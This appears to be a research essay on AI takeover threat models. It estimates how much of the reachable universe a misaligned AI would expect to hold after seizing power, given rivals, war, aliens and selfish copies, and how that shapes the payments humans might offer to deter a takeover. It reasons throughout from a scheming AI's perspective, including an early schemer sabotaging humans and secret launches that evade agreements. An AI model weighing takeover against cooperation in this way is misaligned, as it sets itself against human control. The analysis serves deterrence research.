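The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of an AI's reach while the AI waits, even if no aliens get there first. This loss is tiny as long as nobody else wants the same galaxies, but rivals can make it much larger by launching first or starting a war.

### The yearly loss

The endowment's radius is 16.5 billion light years, and light that leaves Earth a year from now will reach about one light year less than that. A small fractional cut in a sphere's radius reduces its volume by about three times that fraction, so a year's delay loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of the endowment. This is Ord's figure of about one part in 5 billion, or three galaxies.

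A ten-year delay reduces the endowment by about two billionths, or some 30 galaxies, and a thousand-year delay reduces it by two ten-millionths, or some 3,000 galaxies. For an AI that expected to hold a fifth of the endowment, waiting a thousand years would reduce its captured share, s, from 0.2 to 0.19999996.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate in *Eternity in six hours* that probes launched at 99% of light speed could coast about 13.3 billion light years and reach 4.13 billion bright galaxies. If that distance shrinks by about one light year per year, a year's delay puts roughly one of those galaxies out of reach, or one part in 4.4 billion.

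The speed of the probes matters far more than the launch date. At 80% of light speed, the same calculation gives 762 million galaxies, less than a fifth as many. Ord estimates that waiting a billion years would lose about 20% of the endowment, and a similar proportion for slower ships. So an AI choosing between launching at 80% of light speed now and at 99% in a billion years should wait.

Preparing the launch would lose very little of the endowment. Armstrong and Sandberg describe machines that dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. This takes 31 years because each new collector helps power the mining for the next. The swarm would then need at most six hours of sunlight to launch two 15-tonne fusion-powered probes at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself. If that machine had to weigh 500 tonnes, the launch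 would take 11,400 years, but the delay would still lose only about two millionths of the endowment.

Nobody has built any of the technology this plan needs, and the plan is sensitive to how much dust lies between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg say that with ten times as much large dust, it would be hard to get beyond our own small group of galaxies. Like any physical limit, this would reduce both what the AI could gain from a takeover and any payment made from the same resources.

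### When a rival launches first

Suppose two AIs could each take half of the endowment, but one sends probes to every galaxy a year before the other, at the same speed. Its probes arrive first everywhere, and if it can hold what it reaches, the second AI gets nothing. By starting a year late, the second AI loses half the endowment, which is 2.5 billion times what everyone together would lose from a year's delay if nobody were racing.

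An AI that starts later can catch up if its probes are faster. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) shows that over a billion light years, a speed advantage of one billionth of light speed makes up for about a year's delay. Over the 2.5 million light years to the Andromeda galaxy, the advantage would have to be 400 times larger. A small head start therefore matters most over short distances. But collisions with dust and gas limit how fast any probe can safely travel, and if both AIs have reached that limit, the later one can't catch up.

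Below the limit, the richer side should win. It can send probes of the same mass to the same places and use its extra energy to make them faster. The poorer side might respond by sending fewer, faster probes to a few galaxies, but the richer side could do the same if it saw this, so the poorer side's best hope is to keep its plans secret.

A rival with less energy could also start with closer targets. In one of Sandberg's examples, the first group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to reach a destination 200 light years away in 240 years. The second group has less energy and would take 361 years to get there directly, but it can arrive in 214 years if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch. This works only if the first group leaves the nearby stars unclaimed, which Sandberg calls a major strategic mistake.

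A race can leave the average share unchanged. If each of two AIs has an even chance of launching first and taking everything, each still expects half, and a linear AI cares only about that expectation. The losses come from what the AIs do to get ahead. For instance, one might launch before checking that its probes will keep its goals. If haste adds a 10% chance that the whole expansion serves some other goal, the expected share s falls from 0.5 to 0.45. An AI without rivals could wait around half a billion years before losing the same proportion to delay.

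### Why rivals might fight over something they could share

If two rivals agree about their chances of winning a war, there is always some division that both prefer to fighting, because war destroys part of what they are fighting over. For example, if a war would destroy 20% of the endowment, two equally strong AIs can each expect only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of it from fighting, so both would do better with an even split.

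The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational parties might fight despite the costs for three reasons: private information, indivisible stakes and commitment problems. Redwood Research uses this list to explain why humans and AIs might fail to make a deal, and it applies just as well to two AIs dividing the universe.

Private information means that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to bluff. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the resources in dispute. One AI has a secret weapon and puts its chance of winning at 80%, while its rival thinks the odds are even. The first won't accept less than 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the resources, and the second won't accept less than 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Their demands add up to 1.04, so no division satisfies both.

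If a war would destroy a fraction c of the endowment, the two sides can agree only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1/(1 − c). Here that limit is 1.25 and the estimates add up to 1.3, so they can't agree. A war that only delayed the winner by a few decades would destroy so little of the endowment that almost any overconfidence would rule out a deal, which can make war more likely.

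The first AI could reveal its weapon, but that might help the rival defend against it. Redwood Research, citing the political scientist Robert Powell, says this is partly a commitment problem. The AI could safely reveal more if its rival could commit to not exploiting what it learned.

Indivisible stakes seem less likely to cause a war over billions of galaxies, and Redwood Research agrees with Fearon that truly indivisible stakes are rare. The Sun might be an exception at first, if whoever controls it controls the energy for the first launches. Two linear AIs could settle who gets it with a coin toss, since a 50% chance of the Sun is worth half the Sun to them. But the loser might not accept the result, which is again a commitment problem.

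The danger is greatest if striking first is an advantage. Suppose whichever AI attacks first has a 70% chance of winning. Each would then want at least 0.7(1 − c) of the endowment to hold back, where c is the fraction war would destroy. Both demands can be met only if war would destroy at least 29% of the endowment. Both AIs could understand this and prefer peace, yet still be unable to trust each other's promise not to attack. A head start in launching probes creates the same problem, as does rapid growth, such as in a partition between humans and an AI.

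### Wars that damage Earth and wars that end expansion

A war could ruin Earth while barely reducing the endowment. If it set the survivors back a century, they would lose one part in 50 million of the endowment, and if it set them back a million years, about 0.02%, provided that someone was left who would eventually expand. The chance that the AI itself loses the war is included in p.

If a war left nobody able to expand, the whole endowment would be lost. Ord calculates that a delay of 50 million years would lose about 1% of it. An AI that values resources linearly should therefore worry as much about a 1% chance of such a war as about a certain delay of 50 million years.

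This risk is probably highest early on, when AIs still depend on a few chip factories, power stations and human workers. If a war destroyed those before robots could replace them, the winner's computers would eventually fail. Humans might survive and rebuild, but that wouldn't advance the AI's goals unless the humans happened to share them. An AI with self-sufficient industry on several planets would be much harder to wipe out, and one spread over many galaxies harder still. Ord adds that while those galaxies can still reach one another, a war in one place could spread to others.

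### How much rivals would spend to win

The economist Gordon Tullock's contest model gives a way to estimate waste when rivals spend resources to win a prize. Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize worth 1. One of them spends e and the others spend E in total. It wins a fraction e/(e + E) of the prize, or the whole prize with that probability, which is worth the same to a linear AI. Its net gain is

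e/(e + E) − e

It should increase its spending until one more unit of spending wins exactly one more unit of the prize, which happens when E/(e + E)² = 1. Since the rivals are equal, they all spend the same amount, so E = (n − 1)e. Substituting this gives (n − 1)/(n²e) = 1, and therefore:

- each rival spends (n − 1)/n²
- each rival nets 1/n − (n − 1)/n² = 1/n²

| Equal rivals | Each spends | Total wasted | Each nets | Each would get by sharing |
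|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 50% | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3/16 | 75% | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 9/100 | 90% | 1/100 | 1/10 |

Four rivals that fight in this way each end up with 1/16 of the total, a quarter of the 1/4 they would get by sharing equally. The 1/16 already accounts for the division into four, so it replaces the 1/4, and multiplying the two would count that division twice.

The model doesn't fit a struggle on Earth, because the rivals can't use up galaxies they don't yet hold. If four AIs used up the whole solar system fighting over who would expand, but the winner could still launch from another star, they would waste almost none of the endowment. Each would have a one-in-four chance of getting the rest, so s would stay very close to 1/4. Early rivals could still reduce what they expect to hold by taking risks that might end expansion for everyone or send out probes with the wrong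 goals. A one-in-ten risk of either outcome would cut that expectation by a tenth, however few resources the rivals have.

The model fits better once the rivals hold many galaxies and can use them to take more. Sandberg describes something similar for probes that already travel at the speed limit. Neither side can make its probes faster, so each can improve its chances only by sending more. A rival that sends twice as many has about twice the chance of reaching a target first.

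The amount wasted also depends on how strongly spending affects the result. If each rival's winnings are proportional to its spending raised to a power k, the waste in the table is multiplied by k (for k up to 1). With k = 0.1, four rivals would waste only 7.5% of the prize and net about 23% each. The waste therefore depends largely on whether an AI that already holds galaxies can gain much more by spending them, which depends on how expansion and war work over intergalactic distances.

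### Burning the commons

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) gives a reason to expect heavy resource use even without a war. In Hanson's model, colonists travel from star to star, build up resources at each one and launch the next generation of ships. Nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, so each star belongs to whoever arrives first.

After many generations, the colonists at the frontier will be the ones who put everything they can into speed, because the others will have fallen behind. Hanson finds that, on average, only one of the ships launched from a star at the very front survives to settle another. If more survived, the colonists could trade some of that surplus for extra speed and pull ahead. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

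Expansion at the frontier would use up resources that an AI wanted for something else, and colonies that began with its goals might come to value only expansion. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) explores how bad this would be with an example of two neighbouring civilizations, one that fills star systems with happy people and another, the Locusts, that only wants to spread as fast as possible. If caring only about speed makes the Locusts much faster, they will take nearly everything.

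The Locusts' advantage would probably be small. Sandberg calculates that if a civilization turns a fraction f of its mass into probes and uses the rest to power them, with perfect efficiency, the probes leave at √(1 − f²) of light speed. They travel at 96% of light speed with f = 0.27 and at 99.5% with f = 0.1, so reducing f from 0.27 to 0.1 gives up almost two thirds of the probes to make the rest less than 4% faster. By his figures, the mass of one solar system could send at least 5,000 tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at 96% of light speed. An AI that wanted paperclips could therefore send out probes nearly as fast as the Locusts' and still have almost everything left for paperclips.

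Armstrong and Sandberg also doubt that there would be enough generations for Hanson's selection to work. Instead of spreading from star to star, an AI could send probes straight from the solar system to distant galaxies, and each probe could then send others to the stars around it. Only two or three launches would separate the original AI from its most distant colony, so goals would have few chances to drift.

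Hanson says his conclusion assumes that colonies are free to choose their own strategies, that their values vary, and that expansion goes on long enough for selection to dominate. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. An AI that can copy its goals exactly and launch everything from one place seems unlikely to meet his conditions. Several rival AIs that keep changing their probes to beat each other come closer to meeting them.

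Even if launching uses few resources, rivalry could make AIs use the rest too early. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic argue that computation will take far less energy as the universe cools, so a civilization that wants as much computation as possible should save its resources until then. Sandberg puts the possible loss from not waiting at a factor of 10³⁰. An AI that feared raids might use its stockpile now to keep a rival from stealing it, and lose nearly all the value it could have had. This loss is specific to goals that depend on energy-efficient computation, and an AI that wants paperclips has much less reason to wait.

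### Attack and defence between the stars

If a settled galaxy is easy to defend, the AI that reaches it first can probably keep it. AIs then have little reason to keep devoting resources to war, but the initial race to reach galaxies matters more because its results are permanent. If attack is easier, AIs may have to fight over the same galaxies repeatedly, and the contest model becomes more realistic.

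Invaders have a disadvantage. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes the argument that they must carry braking fuel all the way because they have to slow down when they arrive. The first settlers also have to brake, but they don't face attack while doing so. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, stopping a 30-gram payload from 80% of light speed takes a fusion-powered probe weighing 13.6 tonnes at launch, about 450,000 times the payload. An antimatter rocket would need only 3.2 kilograms to stop the same payload from 99% of light speed, so the disadvantage depends heavily on the technology.

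Weapons that only destroy don't need to slow down. A laser beam gives no warning because nothing can arrive before it. But according to 80,000 Hours, which publishes research on global problems, an attacker in Andromeda would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could predict where the stars would be and hit them, but it could not predict the position of a habitat that kept changing course.

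Solid projectiles give a little warning. At 90% of light speed, a projectile takes 4,000 seconds to cross the last light-hour, while light takes 3,600, so a target that can spot the projectile from one light-hour away gets only 400 seconds of warning. A sensor one light-year out could provide about 40 days of warning, or less than four days if the projectile travels at 99% of light speed.

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Beren Millidge concludes that defenders would usually have the advantage, though he warns that he isn't a physicist. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned physics review of his essay, finds that his conclusion may still be right but that several steps in his argument are wrong. For example, Millidge suggests that habitats could shelter behind a giant black hole, but the black hole's gravity would focus light on that region rather than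 block it. His case also relies on defenders scattering into billions of small habitats. That might be a poor way to produce whatever the AI values, and the reduced output would itself be a loss from conflict.

Sandberg has a simpler argument for treating claimed resources as safe. A defender that was about to lose could destroy whatever the invader wanted, for instance by turning matter into energy and letting it escape. The invader would then have spent resources and gained none. This should deter an AI that only wants more matter, but not one that wants to eliminate a dangerous rival. An AI might also still threaten destruction to extort resources.

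These arguments don't apply to an AI whose factories and computers are all in one solar system, because its enemies are minutes or hours away and know exactly where to aim. Attack could easily have the advantage there, even if defence has it between galaxies. In that case the worst fighting would come before the expansion, when a war could use up few resources but might still destroy everyone.

### Agreements that avoid the waste

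Four equal AIs that each expected to net 1/16 from a contest would all gain by agreeing to take 1/4 each. Advanced AIs might be much better than human states at making such an agreement binding. If they could inspect each other's code, they could hide less from each other. They could also build a joint successor to launch every probe, so that no member had a separate fleet to race with.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* concludes that agreements would have to be enforced locally. If one galaxy attacks another, the neighbours may not find out for millions of years, and each would prefer to leave the punishment to somebody else. Every probe could carry a system that all the parties had checked and that would stop the colony from breaking the agreement.

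Preventing breakaways need not take many resources. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilization worried about breakaway groups could send "police probes" across the universe ahead of them, where the probes could stay indefinitely. If only two or three launches separate the first probes from the last colonies, there are also few chances to tamper with the enforcement system.

The parties would have to agree before anyone launched, and then make sure nobody launched in secret. An antimatter probe of the kind Armstrong and Sandberg describe weighs 5 kilograms. At 99% of light speed it carries as much energy as about 650 megatons of TNT, which would be hard to hide on Earth. But the Sun gives off that much in seven billionths of a second, so an AI with its own share of a solar swarm might launch such a probe unnoticed. With one successful probe, it could claim a galaxy and send out many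 more. An agreement would probably require joint control of the swarm, or inspectors inside every part of it.

How long the agreement has to last depends on the balance between attack and defence. If settled galaxies are safe from attack, it only has to last until the galaxies are first divided up, because nobody gains by breaking it afterwards. If they aren't, it has to hold until the groups of galaxies lose contact, in about 150 billion years.

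There is no evidence yet of how well advanced AIs would reach such agreements. But a linear AI can expect a large share without being sure of an agreement. If four equal AIs see an 80% chance of sharing peacefully and a 20% chance of a full contest, each expects 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/16, or about 21% of the endowment. At even odds of a contest, each would still expect about 16%.

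## Estimating the expected share from its parts

An AI that has estimated each loss can combine the estimates into a single captured share, s. Within each scenario, it can multiply the fractions that remain after each loss. It can then average the results across scenarios, weighting each scenario by its probability given that the takeover succeeds.

Each fraction has to be a share of what remains after the other losses. If humans keep 10% of the territory won by an expansion from Earth, the AIs keep 0.9 of that territory, however much of the universe aliens hold. But if humans had a claim to 10% of the whole cosmic endowment, and aliens left only 10% of it for everyone from Earth, the AI would get nothing, and multiplying by 0.9 would badly overstate its share.

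### Four scenarios

All the inputs below are round numbers for illustration, not forecasts.

- **A.** One AI wins, all its copies share its goals, and it meets no aliens. It loses almost nothing to delay, so s is about 1.
- **B.** Five equal AIs with different goals win together. Humans keep 10% and conflict destroys 5% of the rest, so s = 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.171.
- **C.** The same happens as in B, but aliens take 90% of the endowment, so s = 0.171 × 0.1 = 0.0171.
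- **D.** The same happens as in C, but each of the five AIs consists of a million copies that care only about themselves. Dividing by a million gives s of about 0.00000002, or some 340 galaxies.

| Scenario | Weight | Share (s) | Weight × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. One undivided AI, no aliens | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| B. Five AIs, no aliens | 30% | 0.171 | 0.051 |
| C. Five AIs and aliens | 20% | 0.0171 | 0.003 |
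| D. Five AIs, aliens and selfish copies | 10% | 0.00000002 | 0.000000002 |
| Expected share | | | about 0.45 |

The AI has a 60% chance of ending up with 17% of the endowment or less, but its expected share is 45% because Scenario A, in which it gets everything, supplies about 88% of that figure. Scenario B supplies nearly all the rest.

The median outcome in the same table is 0.171, and averaging the orders of magnitude instead of the shares gives about 0.04, because D's tiny share pulls that result down a long way. Both figures are much lower than the ordinary average, which is the only one that matters to a linear AI. An average and a median can differ enormously when the possible values range so widely. When Sandberg and colleagues recombined published guesses about the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, the median was 100 and the average was 53 million.

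### A floor under the expected share

No scenario can contribute less than zero, so the expected share can't be lower than what A contributes by itself:

expected share ≥ (probability of A) × (share in A)

With a 40% chance of A, the expected share is at least 40%, however badly the AI does in the other scenarios. Giving each AI in D a trillion copies instead of a million would not change the average. The expected share can fall below 1% only if the AI thinks A is less than 1% likely, and even then the other scenarios might add enough to keep it above 1%.

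The same argument works for any scenario. If the AI ruled out A and kept the relative weights of the other three, B would have a weight of 50% and contribute about 8.6 percentage points of the 9% expected share. Ruling out B as well would reduce the expected share to about 1.1%, nearly all of it from C.

An AI therefore expects a tiny share only if it is nearly certain that something will divide or take almost all of the endowment. Of the losses considered so far, the loss to aliens comes closest to being that large and certain. An AI that fully accepted the self-indication assumption would rule out both A and B, but on Finnveden's average an expansion from Earth would still get 5%. If the AI also gave itself a 40% chance of winning alone with undivided goals, it would expect at least 0.4 × 0.05 = 2%.

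### Why multiplying averages goes wrong

Multiplying together the average effect of each loss, instead of working through the scenarios, gives the wrong answer when losses tend to occur together. Division and war probably do, since a lone winner has nobody to fight.

Suppose that in half of all possible worlds ten equal AIs split the endowment and a war destroys half of it, while in the other half neither happens. The AI's share is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 in the worlds with both losses and 1 in the worlds with neither, so its expected share is 0.525. Averaging each loss separately gives:

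- the average fraction left after the split is (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55
- the average fraction left after the war is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75
- the product is 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.4125

This is more than a fifth too low. Multiplying the averages assumes that the two losses are unrelated, so it gives equal weight to four combinations. Two of them, a ten-way split without a war and a war without a split, never occur in the example.

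Multiplying the averages can also overestimate the expected share. Suppose a lone AI is only just strong enough to win and has to leave humans half the endowment, whereas ten AIs together would leave humans nothing. If the two cases are equally likely, the average fractions are again 0.55 and 0.75, with a product of 0.4125. But the AI's share is 0.5 in one case and 0.1 in the other, so its expected share is only 0.3. The same two averages can therefore give an expected share of 0.3 or 0.525, depending on whether the AI's losses to humans and to other AIs occur in separate cases or in the same one.

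Multiplying averages gives the correct overall average when the losses are independent. This holds even in the toy example from Sandberg and colleagues, where multiplying averages badly misjudges the chance of an empty galaxy. A linear AI could reasonably estimate its losses to aliens separately and multiply, because the number of alien civilizations doesn't depend on how many AIs win on Earth.

### Weights that allow for winning

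The chance of winning can also be correlated with the share. An AI with allies may be much more likely to succeed than one acting alone, but it gets a smaller share if it succeeds. The weights in the table therefore have to be probabilities given success, which can differ greatly from the probabilities the AI would assign before the attempt.

Suppose an AI thinks it equally likely that it will have to act alone, with a 5% chance of success, or that it will find four equal allies, with a 50% chance. It ignores every other loss. Its overall chance of success is

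p = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.275

Winning alone accounts for only 0.025 of the 0.275 probability of success. If the AI succeeds, the chance that it won alone is therefore 0.025/0.275, or about 9%, and its expected share is 0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × 0.2, or about 0.27. Using the original even odds would give a share of 0.6, more than twice as much, and would overvalue the attempt by the same factor.

An early schemer faces an extreme version of this. Redwood Research gives an illustrative case in which, if an early AI sabotages human efforts, there is a 50% chance that humans end up dominant, a 1% chance that early AIs do and a 49% chance that later AIs do. If the early AI counts any AI victory as success, then p = 0.5, and the weights given success are 2% for early AIs and 98% for later ones. Suppose it would get everything if early AIs won, and thinks there is a 25% chance that later AIs would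 serve its goals. Its captured share is then 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.25, or about 0.27. Almost all of this comes from the guess about later AIs' goals, so an early schemer's estimate of s can be sensitive to a question that hardly matters to an AI able to win by itself.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the four-scenario estimate with one input changed at a time. When the weight of A changes, the other three scenarios keep their relative weights.

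| Input | Original value | Changed to | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of A | 40% | 10%, 20% or 60% | 18%, 27% or 64% |
| Share in A | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Number of AIs in B, C and D | 5 | 2 or 10 | 54% or 43% |
| Human holding in B, C and D | 10% | 0% or 30% | 46% or 44% |
| Loss to conflict in B, C and D | 5% | 0% or 50% | 46% or 43% |
| Alien holding in C and D | 90% | 50% or 99.9% | 47% or 45% |
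| Copies per AI in D | 1 million | 1,000 or 1 billion | 45% either way |

The expected share depends far more on the weight of A and the share in A than on anything else. A tenfold increase in the loss to conflict lowers the expected share by less than three percentage points, while halving the weight of A lowers it by 18 points. Better estimates of how destructive a war would be, or of how much humans would keep, are therefore of little use to this AI unless they also change how likely it thinks A is.

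The row for aliens changes only how much aliens take in the scenarios that already contain them, and those scenarios contribute little to the expected share. Whether aliens exist at all matters more, because it affects the weight of A. If aliens took 90% of the endowment in every scenario, including A and B, the expected share would fall from 45% to about 5%.

Shared goals could raise the expected share. If the 25% chance of shared values implied by *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* applied to all five AIs in B together, and the deductions for humans and conflict stayed the same, the average share in B would double from 0.171 to 0.25 × 0.855 + 0.75 × 0.171 = 0.342. Also making this change in C would bring the overall expected share to about 51%.

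This ranking holds only while A has substantial weight. For an AI that had ruled out A and expected a 9% share, the details of the division would matter a great deal, because increasing the number of rival AIs from five to ten would halve that share.

The four scenarios also leave out some possibilities, such as one undivided AI winning and then losing 90% of the endowment to aliens. If that outcome accounted for 10 of A's 40 percentage points, the expected share would fall from 45% to 36%.

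### What published estimates can supply

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, from around 2021, provides a loose check on the weight of A. Of the 135 researchers surveyed, 75 replied. They were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a category for everything else. In the scenario closest to A, "Superintelligence", a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of complete world domination. The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. The median total for the three in which misaligned AIs take control was 50%.

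Dividing the first figure by the second gives an estimate that a single AI is responsible for about a quarter of takeovers. An estimate of a third would be just as defensible, because respondents gave the three scenarios similar probabilities and medians of separate answers don't have to add up. Respondents also disagreed widely; for each scenario, at least one gave a probability of 70% or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The answers predate today's AI systems, and 69% of respondents said they had already lowered their estimate for the single-AI scenario since entering the field.

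Even so, a quarter is more cautious than the 40% in the table, which also requires that there are no aliens. Suppose one AI wins in a quarter of successful takeovers and B's five AIs win in the rest. Before any loss to aliens, the expected share is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.171, or about 0.38. An AI that gave equal weight to self-indication and self-sampling would expect aliens to leave about 45% of the endowment on average. Multiplying 0.38 by 0.45 gives an expected share of 17%. A 20% chance that the AI's copies care only about themselves would reduce this to about 14%.

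Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how much of the reachable universe aliens would leave for the AI. Before allowing for selfish copies, the estimate is 17%. It would be about 2% with self-indication alone, under which aliens leave 5%, and about 33% with self-sampling alone, under which they leave 86%. If the AI were certain of Hanson's model, under which aliens leave at most 0.15%, the estimate would be no more than 0.06%.

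*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* makes a related calculation to estimate how far promises of payment might reduce takeover risk. It puts the chance that a scheming AI cares about long-term resources at 60%. Given that, it puts the chance that the AI cares how large those resources are at 50%, and the chance that it also doesn't share other AIs' values at 75%. The product is about 20%. Multiplying these estimates doesn't assume they are independent, because each later probability is conditional on the earlier ones. But the result is only the probability that an AI has ambitious goals and rivals who don't share them, not an estimate of how much it would win, and the notes warn against taking the numbers at face value.

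*Until the stars burn out* takes another approach, giving a formula for the volume of space that an expanding agent can expect to control. It predicts that competition among AIs on Earth will occupy a negligible part of the time that a stably expanding AI exists. But even brief competition could greatly reduce the AI's share. Five AIs might negotiate for a week and then each hold a fifth of the galaxies for billions of years, so the length of the competition is a poor guide to how much weight to give a divided outcome.

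## How a smaller share changes the price of cooperation

For a linear AI the refusal threshold is qx/s, so an AI that expects a fifth of the endowment has a threshold five times as high as one that expects all of it. How much this helps humans depends on how high the threshold already was. If an offer deters only AIs with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of success, raising the threshold to five in a billion still leaves the offer useless.

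### Small offers stay small

The table sets trust at 0.5 and compares an AI that expects to hold the whole endowment with one that expects to hold 0.171 of it, the share in Scenario B above.

| Offer | Threshold at s = 1 | Threshold at s = 0.171 |
|---|---|---|
| One galaxy | 1 in 40 billion | 1 in 6.8 billion |
| A millionth of the endowment (20,000 galaxies) | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 342,000 |
| A tenth of the endowment | 5% | about 29% |

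All three thresholds rise by the same factor, but only the rise in the last one, for a tenth of the endowment, is likely to affect what an AI does. An AI with a 20% chance of success would refuse that offer if it expected to keep the whole endowment after winning, but accept it if it expected to keep a fraction of 0.171. Even an early schemer with a 1% chance would turn down the two smaller offers in both columns. An offer of one galaxy would deter that schemer only if the schemer expected to get no more than 50 galaxies from winning.

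The threshold is trust, q, divided by the endowment-to-offer ratio, s/x. The smaller share lowers this ratio from 20 billion to 3.4 billion for an offer of one galaxy, and from 10 to 1.7 for an offer of a tenth of the endowment. If the ratio falls below q, the threshold passes 100%, and the AI would take the offer even if it were certain to win. With an offer of a tenth and trust at 0.5, that happens once the AI expects less than 5% of the endowment.

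### Finnveden's offer of half

Finnveden's offer to a united group of linear AIs, described earlier, shows how a large offer deters more takeover attempts when the AIs expect a smaller share. With only a 50% chance that humans honor the offer and the AIs' trust at 0.25, an offer of half of all future resources is worth 12.5% of the endowment to them. If victory would bring everything (s = 1), the offer deters attempts with up to a 12.5% chance of success. At s = 0.2 that limit rises to 62.5%, and at s = 0.125 or less the offer deters all attempts.

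Finnveden was hesitant about making such an offer because humans would give up half of everything in half of all cases. If the AI expected a smaller share after a takeover, they could offer less. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of success and its trust in the offer is 0.25, as Finnveden assumes. To deter it, humans would have to offer 40% of the endowment if a successful takeover would give it everything (s = 1), but only 8% if it would get a fifth (s = 0.2). If the AI found the smaller offer easier to believe and its trust rose to 0.4, 5% would be enough.

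The 62.5% figure assumes that one AI receives the whole payment. If s is 0.2 because five AIs would divide the winnings, the payment might have to be split. If humans have to win over all five, each receives a tenth of the endowment, and the threshold is 0.25 × 0.1/0.2 = 12.5%, the same as before s fell. If winning over any two would stop the plot, each could receive a quarter, and the threshold would be about 31%. If s is 0.2 because of losses to war, the payment doesn't have to be split, because no other AI needs a share.

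### Losses that shrink the payment too

Some losses reduce what the AI would receive for cooperating as well as what it would win by taking over. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* distinguishes deals about each party's share of the pie from deals about the size of the pie. If humans promise the AI a fixed share, such as a tenth of their future, the AI bears part of the risk that the future turns out small, whereas humans bear that risk if they promise a fixed amount, such as a million galaxies.

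Suppose humans promise a fraction y of whatever an expansion from Earth obtains, and aliens leave a fraction A of the endowment for that expansion. The payment is then x = yA. If the AI would hold a fraction r of the same territory after a takeover, its captured share is s = rA, and the refusal threshold is

qx/s = qyA/(rA) = qy/r

The loss to aliens cancels out, so an AI considering such a promise doesn't have to choose between self-indication and self-sampling. The cancellation is exact only if that loss is the same under human and AI control and is unrelated to the AI's other losses.

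The estimate based on the survey of researchers was 0.38 before any loss to aliens and 0.17 after. With trust at 0.5, a promised tenth of humanity's future gives a threshold of 0.05/0.38, or about 13%. Using 0.17 without also shrinking the payment would give 29%, which overstates how attractive the promise is.

A delay that would hold up any expansion from Earth cancels in the same way, but one that only a takeover would cause, such as a war, reduces only what the AI would win. Humans might also expand more slowly than the AI would. If their ships averaged half the speed of light and the AI's travelled at nearly light speed, humans would reach about an eighth as much, so a given fraction of their future would be worth about an eighth as much to the AI.

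The next table starts with a lone AI that would keep everything and applies one loss at a time. It compares a promised tenth of humanity's future with a fixed grant of one galaxy, again with trust at 0.5.

| Loss | Threshold for a tenth of humanity's future | Threshold for one galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1 in 40 billion |
| Aliens take 90% | 5% | 1 in 4 billion |
| Four equal rivals share the winnings | 25% | 1 in 8 billion |
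| Humans keep 10% after the takeover | 5.6% | 1 in 36 billion |
| A takeover war destroys 5% | 5.3% | 1 in 38 billion |
| The AI is a million copies that care only about themselves | 5% if the copies split the payment | 1 in 40,000 if each copy gets a galaxy |

In the last row, a payment to the whole model cancels the loss, because each copy's payment and its winnings both shrink by a factor of a million. The same is true if copies care somewhat about each other, provided they would split the payment and the winnings in the same way. Humans gain much more if they can pay only the copy that comes forward. A copy that expects 20,000 galaxies from a takeover has a threshold of 5% when humans promise it 2,000 galaxies, which is a ten-millionth of the endowment.

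Every loss in the table makes a fixed payment, including a sum of money, more attractive to one AI or copy. But money buys almost nothing compared with even the smallest of these shares. If a sum could buy the entire solar system, and the AI expected only the 340 galaxies of Scenario D, the worst case considered above, its refusal threshold would still be about 3 in 100 trillion.

Humans can also use uncertainty about aliens to make a promise that is a smaller sacrifice for them. Forethought gives an example in which Beth pays Bill if space resources go to private owners by 2060, and Bill pays Beth if they don't. Bill values space resources more linearly than Beth, so he in effect insures her. An AI that values resources linearly could do the same for humans who value each additional unit less. Suppose aliens are equally likely to take 95% of the endowment or none of it. A flat promise of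 a tenth of what is left is worth 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 5.25% of the endowment to the AI. If humans instead give the AI a tenth only when there are no aliens, the promise is still worth 5%, and humans give up nothing in the case where they have least.

### When each tenfold increase counts the same

Many AIs might not value resources linearly. An AI with logarithmic utility values every tenfold increase in resources equally. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that the prospect of vastly more resources can reduce greed and conflict, even when dividing them is a zero-sum game. This argument applies well to an AI with logarithmic utility, because a tiny fraction of a vast universe would already give it most of what it wants.

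Finnveden uses an estimate that the universe's resources could support 10⁵⁴ lives, and a utility function that hardly distinguishes between amounts too small for one digital human life. If each tenfold increase above one life counts as one unit, the whole universe is worth 54 units. He supposes that humans set aside a millionth of all resources and divide it equally among a billion AIs. Each AI would receive enough for 10³⁹ lives, which is worth 39 units. With trust at 0.5:

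- cooperating is worth 0.5 × 39 = 19.5
- winning everything is worth 54, so the refusal threshold is 19.5/54, or about 36%
- winning a hundredth is worth 52, so the threshold is 19.5/52 = 37.5%

Cutting the share to a hundredth changes the threshold by less than 1.5 percentage points. For a linear AI with the same offer, that cut would raise the threshold a hundredfold, but only from one in 2 quadrillion to one in 20 trillion.

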